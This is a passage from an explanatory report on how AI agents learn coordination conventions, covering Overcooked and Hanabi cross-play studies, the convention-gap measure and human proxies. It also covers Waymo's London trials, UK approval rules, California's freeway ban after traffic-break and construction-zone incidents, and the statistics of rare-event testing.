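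The original Overcooked may not test conventions much. Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in ordinary self-play and another ten in self-play games that started from situations that had arisen when different agents played together. No agent trained with another's policy. The new starting points raised the average cross-play score from 59 to 140 in the largest standard kitchen, and from 138 to 193 in a kitchen whose layout fixes the cooks' roles, close to the self-play score of 200. In two simpler kitchens, agents trained in ordinary self-play already did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves.

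Most of the failures therefore seem to have come from unfamiliar situations. All ten agents drew their starting situations from the same pool, which might have made their habits more similar, so the experiment may understate how much conventions mattered. Even so, a high score in the standard Overcooked kitchens is weak evidence that an agent can recognise a partner's convention. This weakens the case for several of the population methods, whose main results come from those kitchens.

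Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to make conventions matter more. Cooks see only what is near them, and only one of them can see which recipe to make. The table gives scores in three of the new kitchens. The first column of figures is for ordinary self-play agents paired with copies of themselves, and the rest are cross-play scores. Wrong deliveries can make a score negative.

| How the other cook can learn the recipe | Self-play | Cross-play, ordinary | Cross-play, varied starts | Cross-play, Other-Play | Cross-play, Fictitious Co-Play |
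|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A button that reveals it for a penalty | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Only feedback after each delivery | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Watching which ingredients the partner uses | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Varied starting situations helped a lot in the kitchen where a cook could watch the partner's ingredients, but much less in the other two. The kitchen with only delivery feedback tests adaptation most directly, because an informed cook's actions have no fixed meaning there. The two cooks have to build a code during the game by trying a signal and seeing whether the delivery was right. No method came close to its self-play score.

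Newer studies have not filled this gap. Benintendi and colleagues tested their method in the kitchen where cooks watch ingredients and left the other kitchens to future work. *DuoCook* (2026) tests recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 20 maps inspired by Overcooked. The same model controls both cooks, so the study tests planning and teamwork but not adaptation to an unfamiliar partner.

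Many Overcooked studies use games of 400 or 600 steps, which leave little time to see whether an agent improves. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* used 2,400 steps in its human study, partly to compare how well agents adapted within a game. Even in a long game, researchers have to score the early and late parts separately to tell whether an agent adapted or was good from the start.

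### The convention gap

A drop in score when partners change suggests that a convention existed, but not what it was. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, introduced a more precise measure for Hanabi. For every card a player plays, they calculate the chance that it would fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. They then subtract the actual failure rate:

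gap = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)

N is the number of cards played, pᵢ is the predicted chance of failure, and yᵢ is 1 if the card failed and 0 if it didn't.

In one of their examples, hints have established that a card is red or blue and is a 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red pile has reached 1 and the blue pile has reached 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. Eight cards that the player can't see match the hints, and three of them (one red 2 and two blue 4s) fit, so the predicted chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in this position fail much less often than that, they are probably getting information from their partner's choice of hint.

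Fukushima and Puphal used this measure to compare people with off-belief agents, which infer more from a partner's actions at higher levels. The table includes figures from both studies.

| Players | Predicted failure | Actual failure | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |
| People with three older programs | 39.1% | 22.7% | 16.38 |
| Off-belief level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
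| Off-belief level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Off-belief level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |

People had a larger gap than agents at any level but did not score higher. Level 5 agents averaged 24.16 points and the human games averaged 18.52, partly because some human games ended in a third mistake and counted as 0. The gap measures how much safer plays were than they looked, so a player can have a small gap and a high score by avoiding plays that look risky.

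A partner who simply tends to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap, even without a convention in Lewis's sense. An agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe has a gap of zero, however much it could have learned from its partner's hints. Fukushima and colleagues prove only that, if the shuffle is fair and players use nothing but what they have seen in the game, a gap that persists over many games means that partners' choices carried information beyond their literal content.

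How often people's plays failed depended heavily on the partner. The older programs in the table were Full and Intentional, which choose hints by considering what they want the person to do, and Outer, which doesn't. People took literal risks at similar rates with all three, between 38% and 41%, but their plays failed 14.4% of the time with Full and 34.4% with Outer. People seem to have kept treating Outer's hints as meaningful when they were less so. Two participants supplied more than half of the plays, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different programs.

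The measure can also locate a convention error. When a level-5 agent receives a colour hint from a copy of itself and immediately plays the card, the play fails about 1% of the time. When the hint comes from a level-1 agent, the play fails 13.3% of the time, because level 5 treats the hint as a signal to play the card, but a hint from level 1 isn't necessarily one. Together, the two agents average 19.33 points, less than level 1 scores with a copy of itself.

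### Hints about another card

People and level-5 agents mostly agree about common situations. After a colour hint, for instance, the gap for playing the card at once is 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for level 5. They differ most in rarer plays. Sometimes a partner gives a colour hint about one card and the player responds by playing a different card that no hint has pointed to. If the hint is taken literally, the predicted failure rate for this play is 69.6%, but only 5.7% of 193 such plays by people failed.

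These plays fit a technique that H-Group players call a finesse, in which a player hints about one card to get their partner to play another from an agreed position. Level 5 hardly ever uses finesses. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the way it is trained may be unable to produce such hints, so adding more levels might not help. An agent could match people in nearly all common situations and still misunderstand a hint that every player on the site would recognise.

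They also tried to measure how much each of the agents' conventions contributed to their score by blocking it. Whenever an agent was about to make a given kind of play, they made it take its next best action instead. Blocking any common play disrupts the game, so they compared each result with random blocking at the same rate. Blocking the most important kind of play lowered the average score by 0.39 points, but random blocking lowered it by 0.27.

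Conventions mattered much more in combination. Blocking eight kinds of play one at a time lost a total of 0.77 points, while blocking all eight at once lost 1.84. When one kind of play was blocked, the agents often conveyed the same information another way. For example, an agent that could not play a card immediately after a colour hint often played it on its next turn. Blocking the immediate play lost 2.03 points, while forbidding plays of cards known only by colour lost 5.77. An agent that scores about the same with one convention disabled may therefore still rely on conventions, because it may have others that serve the same purpose.

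The losses would probably have been smaller if the agents had been able to retrain. The researchers also could not block indirect hints in this way because the agents used them too rarely.

### What human proxies preserve

Rare conventions are also the ones a human proxy is most likely to lose. Fukushima and Puphal trained a clone on 1,700 of the challenge's released games. It kept the most common convention, immediately playing a newly drawn card after a colour hint, with a gap of 59.9 points. For colour hints that pointed to another card, its gap was −5.7, compared with 61.3 for people. When it played its newest card without a hint about that card, the play failed 95.5% of the time. A clone of level 5, trained on a similar amount of data, kept most of its source's pattern, so cloning can preserve conventions that come up often enough.

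The clone was too weak to play with its own copy and scored 0 in every game, so the researchers measured its conventions with a level-5 partner. This makes the result harder to interpret, because level 5 doesn't use indirect hints as people do. Even a clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would fail if it responded to a hint that its partner didn't mean that way, and a person might too. The clone of level 5 doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because it shares its partner's conventions. Pairing the human clone with a partner that does use the finesse would show whether the clone had forgotten the convention or was using it correctly with the wrong partner.

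The challenge's own proxies learned from far more games and had further training, and nobody measured their gaps in this study. More data improved the clones of level 5, so the official proxies may well have kept conventions that the small clone lost. Their similar rate of giving hints does not establish this, because finesses account for so few plays that a proxy could lose them entirely with almost no effect on an average.

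A proxy may also adapt differently from a person. The challenge's proxies respond to what has happened in the current game, including unexpected actions by their partner, but they are no longer being trained, so they remember nothing from earlier games. After many games, a person would have learned the agent's habits, and might have changed their own or lost patience. A test with a fixed proxy therefore measures how well the agent adjusts to a partner that does not learn between games.

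The human data are also limited, because the figure of 26.16 is for people who have studied one system for one game. Players on hanab.live learn a published system, and even pairs of near-strangers had a gap of 22.1 points, so they seem to arrive with shared conventions. Hospital staff who have worked out their habits over 20 years have no published system. An outsider might find their conventions harder to learn or, in a simple case like the corridor, much easier.

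Recent Overcooked studies try to limit these problems by using several kinds of partner. Zhang and colleagues tested their agents in cross-play, with a human proxy, and with real people. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* also used both proxies and people, and found that agents generally scored lower with people than with other AI agents, which it attributes to participants' varied experience of the game. The Hanabi challenge's proxies have not yet been tested in games with real people. Its researchers say that the ultimate validation of the proxies requires such games, but leave them to future work.

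## Trials in the place of deployment

A simulated partner follows only the conventions that somebody programmed or recorded. On a real street, an agent also meets practices that nobody thought to include, and people who react to the agent itself. Waymo's preparations for London, where it has been testing since autumn 2025, illustrate what a local trial can add.

### From manual driving to supervised software

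Eastern Eye's *Waymo fleet trains on London's unique streets ahead of driverless taxi rollout* reports that, at an early stage, Waymo had 24 cars in London, which staff had been driving manually for two months. According to Waymo, trained local staff drove tens of thousands of miles on London roads, and the company also tested the cars on closed courses. Waymo used the early mileage to train its software in a simulated London. The software then began driving on public roads, with trained specialists behind the wheel.

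The last two columns below are inferences from how each stage works, not findings that Waymo has reported.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Local staff drive | How Londoners behave around a car with a human driver | What the software would do |
| Closed course | Whether the car copes with a staged situation | Practices that nobody thought to stage |
| Simulated London | How the software copes with many variations of known situations | Reactions that the simulated people lack |
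| Software drives, specialist aboard | How the software and real Londoners respond to each other | How people respond to an empty driver's seat |

The cars have to learn some local conventions. Waymo's chief product officer, Saswat Panigrahi, told Saskia Koopman in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that sirens differ between cities and that flashing and solid lights on emergency vehicles can mean different things. A car that learned these signals from recordings made in Phoenix could therefore misread them in London. Panigrahi said that the company trains with local police and that a car can query a remote operator about whether a person waving it through a red light has the authority to do so.

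Zebra crossings are harder to simulate. They have flashing yellow beacons but usually no traffic lights, and Eastern Eye describes them as relying on subtle eye contact between drivers and pedestrians. The law requires drivers to give way to someone already on the crossing, but a pedestrian at the kerb often looks at the driver first to check that the car will stop. A Waymo executive said the company's cars perceive more of their surroundings than a human driver can, which may help them notice the pedestrian. But they cannot make eye contact, so they would have to show their intention some other way, perhaps by slowing early.

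Supervised driving may not properly test how pedestrians respond to a driverless car, because a specialist still sits in the front. Waymo's London cars are left-hand drive, so the specialist sits where British pedestrians expect a passenger. Some pedestrians may look for a driver on the wrong side, while others may see the specialist and take a nod as permission to cross. Comparing crossings with the specialist visible and hidden would show how much this affects pedestrians' behaviour.

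### Incidents and the current service

Residents of Shoreditch complained that Waymo cars kept reversing down a narrow street during overnight tests. Panigrahi said the cars had been collecting data there, and that Waymo now had enough and was avoiding the street. Koopman's *How do you teach a robotaxi to drive in London?*, a longer version of the article, reports that the cars' warning sounds woke people in the early hours and that Waymo formally apologised. In April 2026, a Waymo car entered an active crime scene in Harlesden, though Koopman does not say whether a person or the software was driving.

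A simulator that measures collisions and journey times would probably count a careful reversing manoeuvre as a success. The residents supplied information that such a simulator would lack. But avoiding one street doesn't show that the cars would recognise the same problem in another.

London still has no fully driverless taxi service. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, approved a one-year trial of up to 15 supervised cars from Uber and the British company Wayve, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the cars began carrying paying passengers on 3 September. Each car has a licensed driver who remains legally responsible for it. At that point, no operator had completed the first stage of the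 permit process for driverless services in London. The cars still had drivers at the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly's transport committee doubts that safety results from US cities will necessarily apply to London's complex roads. Witnesses told the committee about hesitant vehicles, unexpected manoeuvres and disjointed dealings with emergency services.

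### What British approval requires

To run a pilot without a safety driver, a company needs an order exempting its cars from certain vehicle regulations, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. The government must also list the cars as capable of driving themselves, and a passenger service generally needs a separate permit. Under the main standard in the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), the cars must drive lawfully and at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The Vehicle Certification Agency assesses this in three ways.

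1. It audits how the company develops, tests and manages the system.
2. It examines the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the requirements.
3. It checks that evidence with spot tests on real roads, on a track and in simulation.

According to *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), a local licensing authority such as TfL has six weeks to accept or refuse a taxi-like service, and is treated as consenting if it doesn't reply. It has no duty to assess how well the cars drive. A separate agency issues the permits and consults the emergency services and traffic authorities that the service would substantially affect. Applicants should also discuss how their cars will interact with officials who direct traffic.

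The department's requirements for the vehicle, the safety case and the operator don't include a separate test of informal conventions. They draw on a UN regulation that was still a draft when the department published its guidance in March. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules require manufacturers to demonstrate safety but don't set fixed test procedures. The demonstration must include simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News (2026).

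One UN provision comes closer to covering social driving, because it forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Britain proposed guidance in April clarifying that ordinary interactions, such as joining from a slip road or waiting to turn, do not break this rule even if others have to adjust their speed.

The general standard still seems to allow assessors to test conventions, since a competent London driver knows how people use zebra crossings. But the listed requirements do not oblige anyone to identify such practices and test each one. TfL does not have to assess the driving, although it probably knows more about London's streets than a national agency does.

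### The California traffic break

In November 2026, a Waymo car in San Francisco failed to respond properly to a traffic break. As Hogan describes it, a police car joins the freeway, turns on its lights and weaves slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where crews can remove debris or deal with an accident.

On 6 November, a Waymo tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were doing this on Interstate 280. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to Rivers. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that one officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

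A newcomer may well not know what a traffic break is. Hogan had never heard of one before moving to California, and the first one he met confused him. Drivers from places where police slow traffic in other ways have no similar experience to draw on, and even in California they see a traffic break only if they are on the right freeway at the right time. The weaving gets its meaning from convention, as an officer's hand signals do, but drivers have a duty to obey it that doesn't depend on convention.

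Hogan nevertheless slowed down and stayed behind the police, as a cautious driver could do without knowing the convention. The video does not show why the Waymo didn't do the same. It may have classified the police car as a slow vehicle to overtake. If so, a fallback rule to stay behind any police car weaving across the lanes with its lights on would have prevented the error.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, giving "recurring incursions" into construction zones as its main reason, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame the day before the traffic break. Similar incursions had happened in May, and Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways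 amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV acted because they continued despite earlier restrictions and corrective action. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* paraphrases a DMV spokesman as confirming that the traffic break "also contributed" to the order.

The record of construction incidents was much longer. Rivers reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents of cars entering closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. Entering a closed lane need not involve misunderstanding a local convention, so the ban is mainly evidence of a different problem. Waymo has suspended freeway trips nationwide. Potter reports that before California lifts the ban, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

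### Three hundred encounters without an error

A trial may include very few examples of a rare practice. Suppose a car handles it correctly in all of n independent encounters. The highest error rate p that this record leaves open at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 300, p is about 0.0099, or 1%. A car with a 1% error rate would have roughly a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing all 300 encounters without a mistake, so a clean record of that length is still consistent with an error rate of one in a hundred.

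| Encounters, all without error | Highest error rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger numbers, 3/n is a good approximation. A single mistake in 300 encounters would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The total distance driven is a poor substitute for these counts. Waymo reports that over 170 million driverless miles in the United States, its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the areas where it operates. That is strong evidence about overall safety. But suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a traffic break once every 10 million miles. The fleet would have met 17, and even if it had handled them all correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 16%. If it had mishandled all 17 without a crash, the crash statistics would be the same.

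At that rate, Waymo would have to drive 3 billion miles to have 300 encounters. It was driving about 4 million miles a week when it published the figure, so this would take more than 14 years. Miles on city streets would not help, because traffic breaks happen on freeways.

The encounters also have to be independent. The three Waymos that entered the same closure on 5 November probably ran similar software and faced the same cones, so they are closer to one failure than three. Similarly, suppose a car passes ten zebra crossings 30 times each. If it always behaves correctly at some crossings and always wrongly at others, the 300 passages are only ten independent tests, and even if the car makes no errors in them, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%.

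Developers could stage rare events instead of waiting for them. For example, police could help them run traffic breaks on a closed course, varying the speed, the number of lanes and the surrounding traffic. This would produce many more encounters, though a few officers repeating the same manoeuvre would add little independent evidence. The number of tests a practice deserves depends on how much harm an error could cause, since rare and harmless mistakes matter little.

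### What a staged release could check

Companies and regulators already release driverless cars in stages. Panigrahi said Waymo would start in a small part of London with a few cars and expand slowly. The additions in the last column below are proposals based on the failures described so far, not documented requirements.

| Check | Documented practice | Proposed addition |
|---|---|---|
| Local practices | Waymo trains with local police before launch, and British guidance encourages talks with community groups | Write a list of practices with residents and emergency crews, and agree what the car should do in each case |
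| Supervised encounters | Waymo tests with specialists at the wheel | Count encounters separately for each practice and set a minimum |
| Limits on operation | British approval can restrict cars to certain streets or weather | Open each kind of road only after the car passes the tests for practices found there |
| Software changes | British pilots must give advance notice of certain changes | Repeat the tests for every listed practice after each change |

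Residents may leave their most familiar habits off the list because they no longer notice them. Recent arrivals and driving instructors could help, since they are more likely to remember what confuses a newcomer. The list will still be incomplete, so developers could keep a few practices out of training and use them to test whether the car defaults to safe behavior when it encounters a practice it doesn't know.

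When a specialist supervising the car takes over early, this prevents harm but also prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done. Developers should therefore record each takeover as a possible error and replay the situation in simulation. For example, 300 encounters with three takeovers should count as 297 without an error and three possible errors.

Limiting where cars operate reduces risk, but cars kept off freeways gather no evidence about traffic breaks. Waymo has partly avoided this problem by continuing freeway tests with specialists aboard. Geographical limits are less useful for practices that can occur anywhere, such as an officer directing traffic. A small fleet may also never produce a surge of questions like the one that overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut.

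Tests must be repeated after each update because an update can break something the car used to do correctly, as the school-bus recall showed. No company could collect 300 new road encounters with every practice each time, but a company could rerun recorded and closed-course cases, then supervise a smaller number of encounters on the road, where people can react to the car's new behaviour.

In British pilots, the Vehicle Certification Agency decides case by case which changes a company must report in advance. It would be sensible for these to include any change to how the software predicts other road users, even if the company doesn't intend it to affect how the car drives.
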